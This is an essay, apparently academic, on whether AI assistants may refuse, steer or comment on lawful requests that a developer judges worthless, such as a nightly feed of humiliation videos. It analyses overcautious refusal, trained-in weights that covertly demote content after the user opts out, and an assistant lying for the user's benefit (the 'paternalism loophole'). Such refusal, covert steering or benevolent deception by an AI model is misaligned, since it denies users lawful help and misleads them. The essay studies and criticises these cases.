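Suppose a man asks his assistant for a nightly feed of humiliation videos. The videos are legal, the contestants are well-paid volunteers, and he is an adult who bears nobody ill will and is content with his taste. The developer could train the assistant to refuse, to supply the feed but suggest something else unless he switches the suggestions off, or to supply the feed without comment.

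If the assistant refuses on the grounds that the videos are worthless, the developer is acting on a judgement that reasonable people dispute. But neutralists object to using political power to act on such judgements, and most of them would let a bookseller decline to stock a book they despise. They have reason to object to the assistant's refusal if the developer has so few rivals that it effectively decides what people can watch, or if a government asked for the refusal.

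Anti-paternalists would first ask why the developer refuses. The refusal insults the man, in Quong's sense, if the developer doubts he can manage his own evenings, but not if it simply does not want to make such feeds. Feinberg's sovereign right does not entitle the man to the developer's help, just as it does not entitle the viewers to the town's grant. The risk of error is a more serious objection. The developer would also refuse a woman who watches the videos to keep her elderly father company, and a blanket rule would give her no chance to explain.

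If the assistant supplies the feed and also mentions a concert, the man loses almost nothing if the developer is wrong about the concert's worth. The endorsement constraint also poses little difficulty, since he will try the concert only if he sees some point in it. Neutralists could still object if the developer chose the suggestion for its worth. One way to check is to see whether the assistant also suggests comedy to people who ask for concerts. If it doesn't, it is probably doing more than helping people discover new things.

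Part of the paternalist insult also remains, and a nightly suggestion may start to feel like nagging. The developer could reduce this by making the suggestion once and not repeating it if the man declines. The developer should also supply the feed at full quality, so that he loses nothing by declining.

Both groups have the fewest objections to an assistant that simply supplies the feed, especially if it treats every lawful request the same way. But the man has not said how long the feed should be or whether each video should start automatically. A developer that chooses these settings to keep him watching could turn twenty minutes a night into two hours without making any judgement of worth. And if he had earlier asked the assistant to help him watch less television, supplying the feed without comment would ignore his own goal.

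The argument for perfectionist defaults therefore best supports giving the user the feed he asked for, along with a suggestion he can switch off. It supports refusal much less, because a user who is refused has no setting to change. Whether adding the suggestion is better than simply complying depends partly on whether it helps people, and there is not much evidence yet that assistants improve people's lives.

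### What switching it off leaves in place

The man's switch may not remove everything the developer has built in. Suppose the assistant ranks videos by his predicted enjoyment multiplied by a weight of 0.8 for cruel videos and 1 for gentle ones. A cruel video with a predicted enjoyment of 9 scores 7.2, so it ranks below a gentle one with a predicted enjoyment of 8. When he turns off suggestions, the line about the concert disappears but the order stays the same.

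The weight would be a real default if it were a setting he could change. He could raise it to 1, and the cruel video would come first by 9 to 8. If training has fixed the weight in the model, he can only ask for crueller videos, and he has no reason to ask unless he suspects that the assistant is holding them back. A language model does not usually contain a single number like 0.8, but training can give it a tendency with the same effect.

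Instructions may not fully undo such a tendency. Laukkonen and colleagues report that, in practice, users still have limited ability to steer a model towards other values. Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that values a model has acquired internally and values requested in a prompt work through distinct mechanisms. A model could then follow the man's instruction in the cases he mentions and its trained tendency in all others.

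Training can also narrow a model's range of answers without anyone intending to filter preferences. Laukkonen and colleagues describe research by Taylor Sorensen and others, who found that after standard alignment training, models gave less varied answers and matched the spread of human opinion less closely. This could make minority tastes less likely to appear in a model's answers, even if every rater tried to be fair.

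A trained-in weight is therefore harder to justify than a default that users can change. Like a law, it gives the person affected no way to opt out, but the council would at least have to publish a law and could repeal it after an election. The absence of a penalty also does less to justify the weight, since she has had no opportunity to refuse. She may still be able to use a rival model, which is an advantage over a law if the rival was trained differently.

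Developers could make these weights easier to contest by publishing the judgements of worth they train for, and by testing whether the assistant still treats equally harmless requests differently after a user has opted out. A community could also retrain an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though this helps a group with money and expertise more than it helps one viewer.

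### Guidance that users have asked for

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. A user who asks for help watching less television has authorised a reminder. Another user could choose an assistant that just follows instructions.

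Their aim is at least mildly perfectionist, because they reject the idea that an assistant should satisfy preferences whether or not those preferences are appropriate. But they base the assistant's authority on the user's consent. They compare the assistant to a lawyer, whose client benefits from expert judgement but keeps the final decision. They also argue that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

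Consent does not settle what an assistant should do for someone who has chosen neither guidance nor plain compliance. If guidance is the default, the developer treats silence as consent, but if compliance is the default, many people who would have welcomed guidance will never ask for it. The developer could avoid both problems by asking each new user once. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist a person's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing.

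Erickson relies less on consent. He would hold companies that make conversational AI to a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of doctors and lawyers to act loyally in their clients' best interests. He argues that the duty arises because the companies design assistants to seem like attentive advisers.

Erickson considers the objection that such an assistant would refuse to help a user who wants tips on the best vape, because vaping is bad for her. He answers that the assistant could give her the information and warn her of the risks, as an adviser rather than a moral authority, and still refuse egregious requests such as illegal ones. Where to draw the line might depend on how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on other people.

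Vaping is a health risk, so this example doesn't require a judgement of worth. An assistant that followed Erickson would probably supply the humiliation videos, perhaps with a warning if the man seemed to be losing sleep, and would tell him if the producers had paid the developer. Erickson's proposal becomes perfectionist only if a person's best interests include having worthwhile pastimes. Its most useful part is the duty of loyalty, because disclosure and a ban on self-dealing address commercial motives directly, without requiring a judgement about the videos.

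### Roles, floors and thick values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role instead of matching anyone's preferences. They point out that the raters who help train assistants usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and may refuse to help her harm others.

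This ideal ranks ways of assisting people, not ways of living, so it is not perfectionist in itself. Whether it has perfectionist effects depends on the assistant's role. A good librarian finds the book a reader asks for, whereas a good music teacher tries to improve a pupil's taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. Because that agreement would be collective, an individual viewer could still be bound by a standard he dislikes.

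Later writers question whether negotiation would produce good standards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, broadly supports moving beyond preferences but warns that participation puts the burden on communities to articulate their values. Communities without the institutions to do this well could end up with worse-aligned systems. Kazeev and Phan object that if the parties' values are bad enough, negotiation may produce standards that endorse those values.

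Kazeev and Phan would instead set minimum standards that are not open to negotiation. They think an assistant should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and should do this accurately, honestly and lawfully. It should not help with bribery, for example, even where most people regard bribery as normal. Once it meets these standards, it should adapt to people's differing values.

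The floor applies whether or not users consent, but it is not obviously perfectionist, because it governs how the assistant behaves and not how users should live. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, so their assistant would presumably make the feed well. They admit that their choice of standards belongs to a particular tradition, but argue that accuracy depends on reality in a way that views about gender roles do not. They reply to the charge that the floor lacks democratic legitimacy by pointing out that majorities have often endorsed unjust norms. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be the one to overrule a majority.

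Kazeev and Phan also identify what they call the "paternalism loophole". An assistant trained only for good outcomes may learn to lie for people's benefit. It might tell the man that the humiliation show has been cancelled so that he goes to the concert. They rule this out by making honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. But they permit framing and emphasis, so the assistant could still describe the concert warmly and the videos coldly.

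In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) look for a way to record what people care about before anyone adds it up. They note that attempts to launder preferences bring in outside judgements, such as what counts as full information. Their proposed "thick models of value" would separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, passing fads and addictions. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people speak without deciding what they say, and deny that the models impose a single vision of flourishing.

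That denial seems only partly right. One approach they discuss counts something as a value only if it is part of living well, so it excludes acquiring wealth, which is only a means. A system built this way might classify the man's liking for the videos as a taste and record nothing. His preference would then get no weight, even though no one had called the videos worthless. This is a thin kind of perfectionism, since it depends on a judgement about which sorts of wanting matter.

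Edelman and colleagues would collect values in a way that brings the person's own view back in. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. If the woman who watches with her father said she looks for something that makes him laugh, the system could record her care for him. A man who watches alone because he finds the videos funny might have nothing to say that the system would accept as a value.
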